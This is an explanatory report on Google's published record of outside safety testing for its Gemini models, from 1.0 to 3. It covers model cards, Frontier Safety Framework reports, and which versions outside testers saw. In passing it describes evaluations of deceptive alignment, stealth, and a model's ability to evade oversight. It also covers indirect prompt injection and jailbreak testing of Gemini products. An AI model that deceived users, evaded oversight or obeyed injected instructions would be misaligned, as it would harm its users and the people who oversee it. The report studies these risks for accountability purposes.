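# What Google has published about outside safety testing of its Gemini models, from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 3

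## The Gemini releases and the documents that report on their safety

Gemini is a family of large AI models that Google has released in successive generations since December 2023. The models take in text, images, audio and video. Google uses them in its chat assistant and parts of its search engine, and outside developers have built many products on them. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, writes the rules Google follows when it assesses the models for severe risks.

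Along with its models, Google publishes accounts of how it has checked them for harmful behaviour and dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Google's own staff run many of these checks, and outside groups run others under what Google DeepMind calls its External Safety Testing Program. External safety testing means safety tests of a model that groups outside Google design and run themselves. Google also uses the word "external" for benchmarks, vendors and panels of users, none of which is external safety testing in this sense.

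### Releases, sizes and versions

| Generation | First release | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | December 2023 | Ultra, Pro, Nano |
| Gemini 1.5 | Early 2024 | Pro, Flash |
| Gemini 2.0 | December 2024 | Pro, Flash, Flash-Lite |
| Gemini 2.5 | March 2025; general availability of 2.5 Pro in June 2025 | Pro, Flash |
| Gemini 3 | 18 November 2025, as a preview | Pro |

The word after the number in a Gemini model's name indicates its size. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first generation, describes Ultra as the most capable model, Pro as a compromise between capability, cost and speed, and Nano as small enough to run on a user's own device. Google dropped Ultra after the first generation, leaving Pro at the top of the range. Flash models are smaller, faster and cheaper than Pro, with Flash-Lite below them. According to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (17 June 2025),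 Google trains its 2.5 models of Flash size and below by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the output of a larger one. Size matters to the safety record because Google concentrates outside testing on its most capable models.

A preview is a version that Google offers to users before declaring the model generally available. The practical difference for a customer is how long the version will last. A reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's developer forum, gives two weeks as the minimum notice before Google withdraws a preview and recommends stable versions for business use. Google gives the stable version its own identifier, so developers using the preview have to switch to the new identifier.

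One model name can cover several versions, which matters when reading safety results. Google labelled the previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro by month and day, so Preview 03-25 is the version of 25 March 2025 and Preview 05-06 is that of 6 May. *Gemini 2.5* reports tests for deceptive behaviour that Google ran on Preview 03-25, but its table of severe-risk results is headed "up to version 06-05" and its overall conclusion covers versions up to 06-17. Readers therefore need to know which version a "Gemini 2.5 Pro" result came from before comparing it with another.

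A model's preview status is a poor guide to how many people use it. Google released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview and began adding it to the Gemini app the same day, according to Axios' *Google rolls out Gemini 3 Pro to power search and app* (2025). Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro*, a page for business customers, lists the model as a "public preview" with a discontinuation date of 26 March 2026. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview*, the corresponding page for developers, lists only the preview version and marks it as shut down. By then Google had released a successor, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) dates from February 2026.

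### Technical reports, model cards and FSF reports

The technical report is a long paper on a whole model family, mostly about architecture, training and benchmark scores. A safety chapter describes the content policies, the training meant to enforce them and the results of safety tests. Google published the first such report with Gemini 1.0 in December 2023 and later revised it. The revised version describes tests that outside groups ran over several weeks on a December 2023 checkpoint, a saved version of the model. A report on Gemini 1.5 followed in 2024. In June 2025, six months after the first 2.0 models came out, Google published a single report covering the 2.0 and 2.5 models.

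A model card is a short document on one model. At first Google wrote them mainly for its own use, with an internal card recording performance and safety measures for each version of Gemini 1.0 that passed review. It published cards in technical reports and in documentation for business customers, and the card for Gemini 1.0 Ultra is an appendix to *Gemini*. Later cards are separate documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the purpose of model cards as giving "essential information", including known limitations, safeguards and safety performance, and adds that this card contains more than earlier ones did. Google also reserves the right to update its cards, so the version online today may differ from the one users saw at launch.

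Google warned in a note to its 2025 safety results that it had recently changed its automated tests to widen their coverage, and that the new percentages are not comparable with those in earlier reports or cards.

The third kind of document is the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) report, named after Google DeepMind's rules for finding and handling severe risks from its most capable models. Each FSF report covers one model and describes which routes to severe harm Google considered under those rules, what it tested, what it found and whether it judged the model acceptable to deploy. In June 2025, this material took up about nine pages of the Gemini 2.5 technical report. In November, Google published the material for Gemini 3 Pro as a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025). On its web page about the framework, Google DeepMind directs readers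 to these reports for full results and to the model cards for a summary.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind issued the first version of the framework on 17 May 2024 and new versions on 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026. The February 2025 version applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the September 2025 version to Gemini 3 Pro. The February 2025 version covered four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; cybersecurity; machine learning research and development, where the worry is AI that speeds up or automates AI development; and deceptive alignment, in which a model covertly works against human control. By November 2025 Google had added harmful manipulation and replaced deceptive alignment with misalignment, which it treated as an exploratory area.

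For each area, Google defines one or more Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. One example is CBRN Uplift Level 1, where "uplift" means help beyond what a person could achieve without the model. In Google's definition for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model reaches this level if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and so substantially increase that person's ability to cause a mass-casualty event.

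Google tests at intervals, so a model could pass a CCL between two rounds. To guard against this, the company sets an alert threshold significantly below the CCL. If a model's test results stay under the threshold, Google expects that no model will reach the CCL before the next regular round. If they go over it, Google works out how close the CCL is and prepares a response, which may include more frequent tests and earlier safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google judged that it had not reached the CCL. The method depends on capabilities growing fairly smoothly from one model to the next, because a sudden jump could take a model past both the alert threshold and the CCL at once.

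Definitions also change between versions of the framework, even when a level keeps its name. In the third version, CBRN Uplift Level 1 concerns uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" in set scenarios, measured by the additional harm expected. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a variant for extended reasoning, reached the alert threshold for this level under the older rules. Google at first could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL itself, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold under the newer rules, which Google DeepMind considers better calibrated to real-world harm. Yet Gemini 3 Pro beat Deep Think on a set of biology laboratory questions and showed no significant change on a virology test, so the new definition probably explains more of the difference than any loss of capability.

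The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came too late to apply to the models up to Gemini 3 Pro. It adds Tracked Capability Levels, which mark significant risks at lower levels of capability than the CCLs. Its wording on outside involvement is loose. Google lists involving external parties "where required or appropriate" among the core components of such frameworks, and says it "may" engage outsiders, including governments.

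### Who designs a test and who runs it

Google does much of the testing described in these documents itself. Developers run some tests repeatedly during training to see whether the model is improving. Internal specialists also do red teaming, in which people or programs imitate an adversary and try to make the model behave harmfully. By 2025 Google had automated part of this work, using some Gemini models to write the attacks and others to help judge the answers.

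Google's assurance evaluations are internal tests, but they are the ones most easily mistaken for outside tests because Google describes them as "arms-length". A group of Google staff separate from the model's developers runs them at the end of important stages of training. The group keeps its questions from the developers and gives them only general findings, so that they can't train the model, deliberately or otherwise, to pass a known set of questions. The results go to Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body, and inform the decision to release. This separation protects the quality of the tests, but the company that wants to release the model still designs them, runs them and interprets the results.

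A test can include outsiders and still be internal. For Gemini 1.0, Google used both its own red teamers and outside experts. For Gemini 3 Pro, it recruited 610 people through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants, to test whether conversation with the model changed their beliefs and behaviour. Outside academics chaired and staffed the ethics committee that approved the study, but Google designed the study, ran it and analysed the answers.

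Google also ran Gemini on benchmarks built by outside organisations, but this does not mean that those organisations tested Gemini. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method of scoring, and once its makers have released it, anyone with access to a model can use it. In its CBRN work on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google used multiple-choice questions from SecureBio and FutureHouse, and from a public set called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. For machine learning research, it used RE-Bench, seven research tasks that each take a human expert several hours, and ran the model with software from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

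Google's choices in running a benchmark can be substantial. It left out two of the seven RE-Bench tasks because they needed internet access, which it did not allow for security reasons. It also set the alert threshold above the human score because it considered short, self-contained tasks like these especially easy for AI systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best attempts scored between 50% and 125% of the best expert solutions, and Google reported that the model had not reached the threshold. Google's reasoning is defensible, since the tasks cover only a small part of AI research, but the people who built the benchmark did not make that judgement.

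For its main cybersecurity benchmark, Google worked out which skills a serious attack requires and obtained challenges to match from an outside vendor. *Gemini 2.5* reports 48 challenges. The later FSF report describes 50, developed with a third party, and a newer, harder set from the same source. An outsider helped write the tasks, but Google specified what they should measure, ran the model on them and had experts decide what the scores implied for the CCL, so this is not external safety testing by the definition above.

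In external safety testing, the outside group designs the tests as well as running them. For Gemini 1.0, Google gave each group guidance on scope, and the groups then devised their own methods and prompts and wrote their reports independently. In 2025, Google likewise instructed its testers to develop their own methods. The groups are independent in their methods, but Google selects them, grants them access, and summarizes their findings in its documents. These summaries appear under "External Evaluations" in *Gemini* and "External Safety Testing" in the 2025 technical report. In the FSF report on Gemini 3 Pro, they are spread across the risk areas, next to Google's own results.

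Two cases fit the definition less well. For Gemini Advanced, the paid chat service built on 1.0 Ultra, Google counted as "external testing" the feedback of 120 prominent users, trials by 50 more users recruited by a vendor, and attacks by security testers from a partner agency. Google says that the groups that examined the underlying model designed their tests independently, but it does not say this about the Gemini Advanced testers, so their work is closer to a product trial. The other case is a randomised laboratory trial that Google drew on when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro for biological risk. An outside laboratory ran the trial, but it covered several companies' models, and the Gemini model tested was the older 2.5 Pro.

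## Which releases outsiders tested, and in which version

Google has reported external safety testing for every generation of Gemini from 1.0 to 3, but only for the largest models in each. In the two most recent cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the testers used an earlier version than the one Google released. The record for the first generation is harder to follow because Google rewrote it after publication.

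### Gemini 1.0

*Gemini*, the report Google published on 6 December 2023, contained one paragraph on outside testing. Google wrote that outside partners stress-tested its models to find blind spots, using both structured evaluations and unstructured red teaming, and reported periodically to the Google DeepMind team. The tests covered, among other things, areas in the White House Commitments, voluntary promises on AI safety that Google and other companies made to the US government in July 2023.

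Google wrote this paragraph in the present tense, as a description of its practice, and gave no model size, version or date, so outsiders might have tested Ultra, Pro or both. Ultra was not yet generally available, and Google promised in a footnote to update the report with more detail before it was.

The revised version of *Gemini* has a section headed "Gemini Ultra External Evaluations". Google had begun working with a small set of outside groups in 2023, it explains there, and gave them a December 2023 checkpoint of Ultra. Four areas follow:

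- autonomous replication, meaning an AI system's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help
- CBRN risks
- cyber capabilities and cybersecurity
- societal risks, including unfair treatment of particular groups, neutrality, factuality and information hazards.

Google chose the groups for their expertise in these fields. They presumably tested the models in the same fields, but Google does not say what each group tested and reports none of their findings.

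Google also changed its description of the testers from "partners" in December to "independent external groups who are domain experts". It added that their results went to governance groups as well as to the internal team. Google may have tightened its arrangements since December, or only described them more fully.

The new passage is undated, but Google most likely added it during 2024. The revised report calls Google's chat service "formerly known as Bard", so this wording dates from after the name change. Testing lasted several weeks on a December 2023 checkpoint, so the passage is unlikely to date from before January 2024. The 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 also refers to the 1.0 report in phrases that match the new passage and not the December paragraph. It is less clear that Google kept its promise to add the passage before Ultra became generally available, because the revised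 report already describes a paid service running on Ultra.

Neither version of the report makes clear whether outside groups tested Pro. Google says the revised safety results focus on Ultra and Gemini Advanced. It included Pro in its own tests for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking challenges and attempts to persuade people in conversation, but the passage on outside groups covers only Ultra. The only statement that might include Pro is a general one, in both versions, that outside groups stress-test "our models".

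Even for Ultra, outside groups tested a different version from the one subscribers used. Google made two variants of its 1.0 models. One was tuned for its own chat service, including Gemini Advanced, and went through separate product trials. The outside groups tested the other, the API models, which were for developers building their own products. Google describes this variant as production-ready, with safety training already applied, so it was probably close to what developers later received. Most of the testing took place with safety filters on, because Google wanted conditions like those an ordinary user would meet, though groups working through the programming interface could turn some filters down or off.

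### Gemini 1.5

For Gemini 1.5, outside groups received a February 2024 checkpoint of 1.5 Pro, again an API model. This account is second-hand, based on a passage from the technical report that a participant quoted in an online forum discussion.

According to that passage, the groups had the model for several weeks, through both a chat window and a programming interface, and could turn the safety filters down or off. Google chose them for expertise in areas "such as" societal, cyber and CBRN risks. Autonomous replication is not among them, but these areas are only examples, so its absence doesn't show that Google dropped the subject. The participant adds that the report later discusses some results of the outside tests. If so, Google published findings for 1.5 that it had not published for 1.0.

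### The choice of models in the 2.0 and 2.5 generations

According to *Gemini 2.5*, Google selects its most capable models for outside testing, those with "the largest capability jumps" over earlier models. Google calls this a heuristic and does not define how large a jump has to be. It selected 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro. As of 17 June 2025, the date of the report, Google had not arranged any external safety testing of the Flash models.

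Gemini 2.0 Pro is on this list even though the report mentions it mainly as a point of comparison. The report introduces four models (2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite), and outsiders had tested only 2.5 Pro. The tests of 2.0 Pro included early versions, but Google does not identify them or say whether testers also saw a later one. The findings it describes are about 2.5 Pro.

Concentrating on the strongest model makes sense for the most severe risks. If the best model of a generation cannot give useful help with a biological weapon, a weaker one with similar training probably cannot either. There are also few specialists who can run such tests. This approach works less well for harms that depend more on how a model behaves than on how much it knows.

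Outside groups tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read while carrying out a task for someone else. Their results are a poor guide to 2.5 Flash, because resistance varies between models. In Google's own tests, 2.5 Flash resisted these attacks better than 2.5 Pro did. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better than 1.5 Flash against two types of attack but worse against a third, for which Google reports a 16.2% rise in the attackers' success rate.

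The number of people using a model matters as well. Google presents 2.0 Flash as a model for everyday tasks and Flash-Lite as one "built for at-scale usage". A minor fault in either model could affect more people than the same fault in Pro, yet the number of users is not part of the selection rule. Google ran its own baseline safety tests on both 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, but nobody outside its internal testing program checked 2.5 Flash before release.

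### What Google disclosed about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when

Before the technical report came out in June, Google described the safety of Gemini 2.5 Pro in model cards, which it revised as new versions appeared. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, does not mention outside testers. It lists development tests, human and automated red teaming, assurance evaluations, Frontier Safety Framework evaluations and review by Google DeepMind's internal council. Google describes the list as incomplete, so the card does not rule out outside testing. Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities, the first of them "coming soon".

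Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) had grown from 7 pages to 17 by 9 May, mostly because Google had added a section of severe-risk results. In the updated card, Google says it tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks both internally and through third parties, but is reporting only the internal results. This omission matters more for chemical risks, because Google says it was not running open-ended expert assessments of them itself, while its outside testers did cover chemistry.

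The June report repeats these sentences and adds a cross-reference to a new section on external safety testing, where Google summarises the results. Readers of the card had to wait more than five weeks for those results. The card also doesn't identify the version that the third parties tested. It may not have been Preview 05-06, the version named in the June report, because Google updated the card only three days after that version's date, and the card's wording is general enough to refer to earlier work on 2.0 Pro.

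Names and figures also changed from one document to the next. In April, "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" meant the 25 March version. In May, Google renamed that version "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and gave the "Preview" label to the 6 May version. In June, it reported results for "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25", apparently the March version. Readers have to use the date in the label to identify which model an outside group tested, because the rest of the name is unreliable.

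The March version's safety scores also changed, although the model had not. Google reports these scores as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro 002. In the first two rows below, a more negative number means fewer violations. In the third, a larger positive number means the model followed instructions better while remaining safe.

| Google's automated test | March version, card of 16 April | March version, card of 9 May | Preview 05-06, card of 9 May |
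|---|---|---|---|
| Text safety | −3.6% | −7.0% | −8.6% |
| Image-to-text safety | −4.2% | −0.8% | −2.8% |
| Instruction following | +12.6% | +4.3% | +10.9% |

This is the effect of the changed tests that Google warned about. The differences between the first two columns are larger than some of the differences between the March and May models, so a reader who compared one number from each card could easily mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

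### From Preview 05-06 to the final Gemini 2.5 Pro

The outside groups had Preview 05-06 for "a number of weeks". Google states that they did not test the final candidate. It wanted early findings to see whether and where the model needed further safeguards.

Google's documents refer to four versions of the model in twelve weeks, dated 25 March, 6 May, 5 June and 17 June. An outside group that needed a month to test one version would have finished at about the time the next arrived.

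Preview 05-06 was also a public model, released when the March version had been in use for six weeks. The testers used it through AI Studio, Google's website for developers, where they could adjust the safety filters as far as AI Studio allows. Google gives no start or end dates for the tests, so some or all of them may have taken place while the public was already using the model. The report therefore establishes that outsiders tested a preview of 2.5 Pro before the report came out in June, but not that they tested it before anyone else could use the model.

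Google published results on its main cybersecurity benchmark for three successive versions, and these give the clearest measure of how much changed after 6 May.

| Version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy challenges solved | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 6 of 8 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 12 |
| 6 May (tested by outsiders) | 5 of 8 | 13 of 28 | 4 of 12 |
| Up to 5 June | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 |

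Preview 05-06, the version given to outside testers, solved a third of the 12 hard challenges, which Google sets at the level of an experienced professional. By June the model solved half. Google said in May that the model struggled with "most" of the hard challenges, and in June changed this to "many". Part of the rise may come from the method, since Google counts a challenge as solved if one attempt succeeds, and it allowed 30 to 50 attempts at each for the June figures. The set of challenges is also very small. Still, the outside testers had already judged Preview 05-06 capable at cybersecurity tasks, and these results suggest that the released model was probably somewhat more capable than the one they tested.

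Later versions do not improve at everything. Between the March and May versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 70.4% to 75.6% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but fell from 86.7% to 83.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Google described the two versions as similar overall, with a significant improvement in code.

### Gemini 3 Pro

In November 2025, outside testers again had an earlier version. Google DeepMind's FSF report describes it only as "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro, without a date label like the one for Preview 05-06. Readers therefore can't look up the tested version's scores the way they could in June.

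Google applies the outside test results to the released model because, it says, the final version "did not present a material capability change". It bases this on the capability evaluations it runs on successive candidates during development, which include automated benchmarks and cover general ability, model behaviour, efficiency, coding, reasoning and performance across languages. Google uses these evaluations to decide whether a new version needs another round of severe-risk tests. In explaining its decision on the outside tests, it does not give either version's scores or say how large a change it would consider material.

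Google also used the earlier version for some of its own tests. It ran its full set of CBRN evaluations on that version, then a limited set on the final one as a precaution, and found too little evidence of change to justify repeating the full set. It also used the earlier version to test stealth and situational awareness, which are a model's ability to evade oversight and to understand its own circumstances. Google expected the final model to perform similarly. It reports results for the final version on cybersecurity, manipulation and machine learning research.

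Google repeatedly describes the outside findings as consistent with its internal ones, but the two sets of tests did not always cover the same version. In cybersecurity, the outside groups tested the earlier version, while Google's main result, 11 of 12 hard challenges solved, came from the final one. The agreement is some evidence that the two versions are alike, but it confirms Google's score less strongly than an outside test of the final version would have.

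### What a test of an earlier version can show

If testers find that an early version of a model can do something dangerous, such as produce a working attack, the final version probably can too, because further training tends to preserve or extend a model's abilities. Safeguards added after the test may stop the model from giving such help, but someone has to repeat the test to find out.

Whether a reassuring finding still holds for a later version depends more heavily on how little the model has changed. The alert thresholds in Google's internal testing are meant to allow for such changes, as the May model card illustrates. The March version had stayed below the thresholds for CBRN, machine learning research and deceptive alignment, so Google reasoned that Preview 05-06 was unlikely to reach the CCLs in those areas and did not repeat the tests. In cybersecurity, where the March version had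 passed an alert threshold, Google reran some of the tests. The decision not to repeat the other tests relies on a safety margin that Google sets before it sees the results.

Google has become more cautious about what it infers when a model stays below an alert threshold. In the May card, it wrote that "we can assume" models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the critical capability level (CCL). In the June report, it wrote that such models are "unlikely" to reach it.

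The published outside findings have no comparable margin. Many are judgements expressed in words rather than numbers, for example that a model's answers were accurate but not detailed enough to act on. Such a judgement may hold for the next version, but readers can't tell from it how much the model would have to improve to make it wrong.

Findings about behaviour are even harder to carry over to a later version. Some outside groups tested how readily a model deceives its user or complies with a harmful request, and developers can change such tendencies late in training without much effect on benchmark scores. The two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the May card are an example. Google considered them similar in most capabilities, but on the same set of tests the later one had fewer safety violations on text and images and was much better at following instructions while remaining safe, although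 its violations across multiple languages rose slightly. Google routinely evaluates the behaviour of new candidates, so it may well have checked Gemini 3 Pro for such changes, but its stated reason for relying on the outside results concerns capability.

There are still good reasons to test early. Outside testing takes weeks, and if it finds a serious problem in the final candidate just before release, the company must either delay or rush a fix. Google treats the results for Gemini 3 Pro as a baseline and expects safety to improve as it adds safeguards, which is a sensible use of an early test. But the version that ships also needs a short repeat test. Google did this internally for CBRN risks with Gemini 3 Pro. It describes no such repeat by the outside groups, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro its account rules one out.

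### Releases after Gemini 3 Pro

Under the approach in the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google tests a new frontier model for severe risks at its first release, and tests later versions again if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. How much testing a release receives therefore depends partly on whether it counts as a new model, an update or a new way of running an old model.

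An upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think in early 2026 raised this question. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses it in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The upgraded Deep Think turned out to be Gemini 3.1 Pro in a different configuration. It scored far higher on benchmarks than its predecessor and was released without safety results. According to Mowshowitz, Google did not think the added capability triggered requirements under its Frontier Safety Framework, but said it had run additional safety tests and would share them shortly. Mowshowitz welcomed the tests but objected to the claim that the framework did not require them. His objection has some force, because a large rise in benchmark scores looks like a material increase in performance, whatever the underlying model. Google's assurance, as he relays it, was about safety testing in general, not testing by outsiders.

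In the February 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind calls the model its most advanced for complex tasks. That would satisfy the first half of the 2025 selection rule. Google decides whether a model meets the second half, a large jump in capability. As of July 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was the only model Google DeepMind named under the safety reports on its framework page, though a report on a later model could have appeared elsewhere.

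The cards published in 2026 for smaller models contain little about outside testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the approach to evaluation. That reference explains which methods Google uses, but it is not evidence that an outside group tested the smaller model. Google DeepMind (2026) credits the company's internal safety and responsibility teams in its 26 March card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a model for real-time voice and video conversation.

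### The record by release

The table covers what each document discloses about outside testing. "None named" means that the document mentions outside testing without identifying a version.

| Model | Document and date | Version outsiders tested | Domains named | Findings published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | *Gemini*, first version, 6 December 2023 | None named | Areas in the White House Commitments | No |
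| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | *Gemini*, revised version, passage probably added in 2024 | API checkpoint of December 2023 | Autonomous replication, CBRN, cyber, societal | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 technical report, 2024 (second-hand) | API checkpoint of February 2024 | Societal, cyber and CBRN, given as examples | Some, according to the second-hand account |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | *Gemini 2.5*, 17 June 2025 | Early versions, undated | None specific to this model | None specific to this model |
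| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model card, 16 April 2025 | No mention of outside testing | None | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model card, 9 May 2025 | None named | CBRN, including chemistry | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *Gemini 2.5*, 17 June 2025 | Preview 05-06, not the final version | Autonomous systems, cyber, CBRN, societal | Yes, in summary |
| Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash models | *Gemini 2.5*, 17 June 2025 | Not tested by that date | None | Not applicable |
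| Gemini 3 Pro | FSF report, November 2025 | "Similar earlier version", undated | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine learning research, misalignment | Yes, in summary |

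## How the outside groups were chosen and what Google did with their findings

For every generation of Gemini, Google has said it chose its outside testers for their expertise. It has been less consistent about what kinds of organisation they were and whether it paid them. Its account of what happened to their findings is fullest for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Expertise in which fields

For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google looked for expertise in fields that included those in the White House Commitments, a US executive order on AI, and the Bletchley Declaration, which countries agreed at an AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023. Google doesn't match its four test areas to these texts, but the wording of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains the commitments, and the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*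 (2023) suggests where most of those areas came from.

| Google's area for 1.0 Ultra | White House Commitments | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Models that can copy themselves | Problems of control, in general terms |
| CBRN | Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Biotechnology |
| Cyber | Help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Cybersecurity |
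| Societal risks | Bias and discrimination | Disinformation |
| No equivalent | Tool use and control of physical systems | No equivalent |

The commitments look like the main source. They are the closer match on autonomous replication and the unfair treatment of particular groups. They also call for "independent domain experts", which is almost the wording Google later used for its testers. Google's interest in factuality is closer to the declaration's language on disinformation. Neither text lists nuclear risks in these passages, so Google may have taken them from the executive order or from the usual grouping of CBRN weapons.

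The White House list includes tool use, but Google's list of fields in which it sought outside experts does not. Google did address tool use in its own hacking tests, where it gave the 1.0 models a command line.

Google began working with the groups sometime in 2023, perhaps before the declaration existed. The three texts may therefore describe the testers' fields after the fact, rather than list the fields Google used to choose them.

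The later reports do not tie the choice of testers to government texts. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind added experience in evaluating models as a criterion alongside domain expertise. This is sensible, because a chemist who has never tested a language model may give up after a refusal that an experienced tester would get around, and so underestimate what the model can do. The criterion also favours established evaluators, who are few and may work for several AI companies.

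### Types of organisation

In the Gemini 1.5 report, Google says its outside testers included academia, civil society and commercial organisations. In the Gemini 2.5 report, it mentions only civil society and commercial organisations. Academic groups may still have taken part, since Google says only that the testers "included" these types. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google describes the testers as specialist independent groups but does not say what types of organisation they were.

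None of these lists includes a government body, although a government body tested at least one of the models. In April 2025, Google (2025) filed a report on its AI safety practices with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors how companies apply a G7 code of conduct for advanced AI. In it, Google wrote that the external groups for Gemini 1.5 included "domain experts and a government body", which it did not name. The lists in the technical reports are therefore poor evidence that no government body tested later models.

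The type of organisation matters partly because Google and other AI companies had pledged to explain how, if at all, governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google might have broken this pledge, because it had not answered direct questions about whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to US or UK government evaluators. Google's list for Gemini 1.5 covers two of the four groups in the pledge, and its list for 2.5 covers one. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google explains how outsiders took part but not which of the four groups they came from.

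### Payment, time and method

Google says it paid the groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro for their time, but it does not say how much. It does not mention payment in its accounts of outside testing for 1.0 Ultra or Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini 1.5 statement may refer only to the private groups. Read literally, it also covers the government body, but it seems unlikely that Google paid that body.

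The testers had black-box access, meaning they could prompt the model and read its answers but not inspect its internal workings. The longest continuous access any group had before release was between three and five weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of AI developers based partly on a survey of the companies.

Some groups worked on the tests full-time and others part-time. For Gemini 1.5, Google described part-time work as one to three days a week in the technical report and one to two days in the OECD filing. Over five weeks, a tester working one day a week would have five days with the model, while a full-time tester would have 25. Google does not say which groups were part-time, so readers can't tell how much testing time was behind a finding of no serious risk.

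The groups were free to choose their own methods. Some tried to provoke harmful behaviour by hand and reported what they saw, while others built automated tests and reported numbers. This variety makes it more likely that someone will find a problem Google's own tests miss, but it also makes the results hard to compare.

Google's specialists stayed in contact with the groups throughout, but Google describes their role differently for each model. For 1.0 Ultra, they offered advice based on their own tests of the model. The groups testing 1.5 regularly presented their work to Google teams and received feedback on what to do next. For 2.5 Pro, Google says only that its experts were available to understand the groups' methods and findings. Advice from people who know the model can save part-time testers much wasted effort. It can also steer them towards questions Google already has in mind, and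 the later wording may reflect an effort to avoid this.

### The testers of Gemini Advanced

*Gemini* also covers the product trials of Gemini Advanced in its section on external evaluations. Most of these testers took part as users, not as experts on dangerous capabilities. The 120 prominent users, whom Google calls "power users, key influencers, and thought-leaders", gave feedback through the service and, where possible, in long interviews. They commented on the chatbot's safety, persona, features, coding and factual accuracy. The 50 users recruited by a vendor tested the service more generally.

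This kind of feedback helps find faults that ordinary people will run into, such as offensive replies. It can't settle whether a model has a dangerous capability, because most users can't judge the answers. It takes a specialist, for example, to say whether instructions for handling a pathogen would work. In Google's own CBRN tests of the 1.0 models, experts graded the answers to 50 hostile questions in each of three fields. Their criteria included how accurate an answer was and how far a non-expert could act on it.

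Tests of Gemini Advanced covered the safety filters and other protections on top of the model, as well as the model itself. If a filter blocked a dangerous answer, the tester learned that the product had worked, but not how the model would have answered without the filter. Some of the groups that tested 1.0 Ultra directly could turn filters down or off to see those answers.

The partner agency's security testers were more like the expert groups, because they had relevant skills and behaved as adversaries would. They attacked the service with prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and looked for security failures in the user interface. But they were looking for weaknesses in the product, whereas an expert test of cyber capability measures whether the model could help someone attack other systems.

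Google uses "external" even more loosely in the OECD filing, where external red teaming includes live hacking events, research grants and rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. These involve many more people than the External Safety Testing Program, but Google does not describe them as pre-release expert assessments of a particular Gemini model.

### From a finding to a decision

Suppose an outside group gets Gemini 2.5 Pro to give a worrying answer. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google describes what happens next:

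1. The group sends Google its analysis and findings, along with the raw data and materials, such as its prompts and the model's responses.
2. Google staff review the data and transcripts in detail, and Google DeepMind's subject experts give the outputs severity ratings. They base these on the company's own harm frameworks and safety policies.
3. The experts note whether the outputs cross any of the CCLs.
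4. Google DeepMind passes the findings to the teams that develop the model and to product policy teams, including some elsewhere in Alphabet, Google's parent company. It also reports them through its governance processes.

The ratings put results from very different tests on a common scale, which Google needs to decide what to fix first. They also require much judgement, especially when the experts consider the CCLs. Google's conclusion about CBRN risks for 2.5 Pro depended on whether the model could consistently help someone through all the difficult stages of making a weapon. A single transcript can show that the model helped accurately with one stage, but an expert still has to decide what this implies about the others.

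Google also uses the findings to look for gaps in its own testing. One group tested 2.5 Pro for harms to democracy and for radicalisation, and Google had no matching internal tests. The External Safety Testing Program sent those findings to the relevant teams so they could monitor the problem and reduce it where necessary. Google does not say whether it later built such tests itself.

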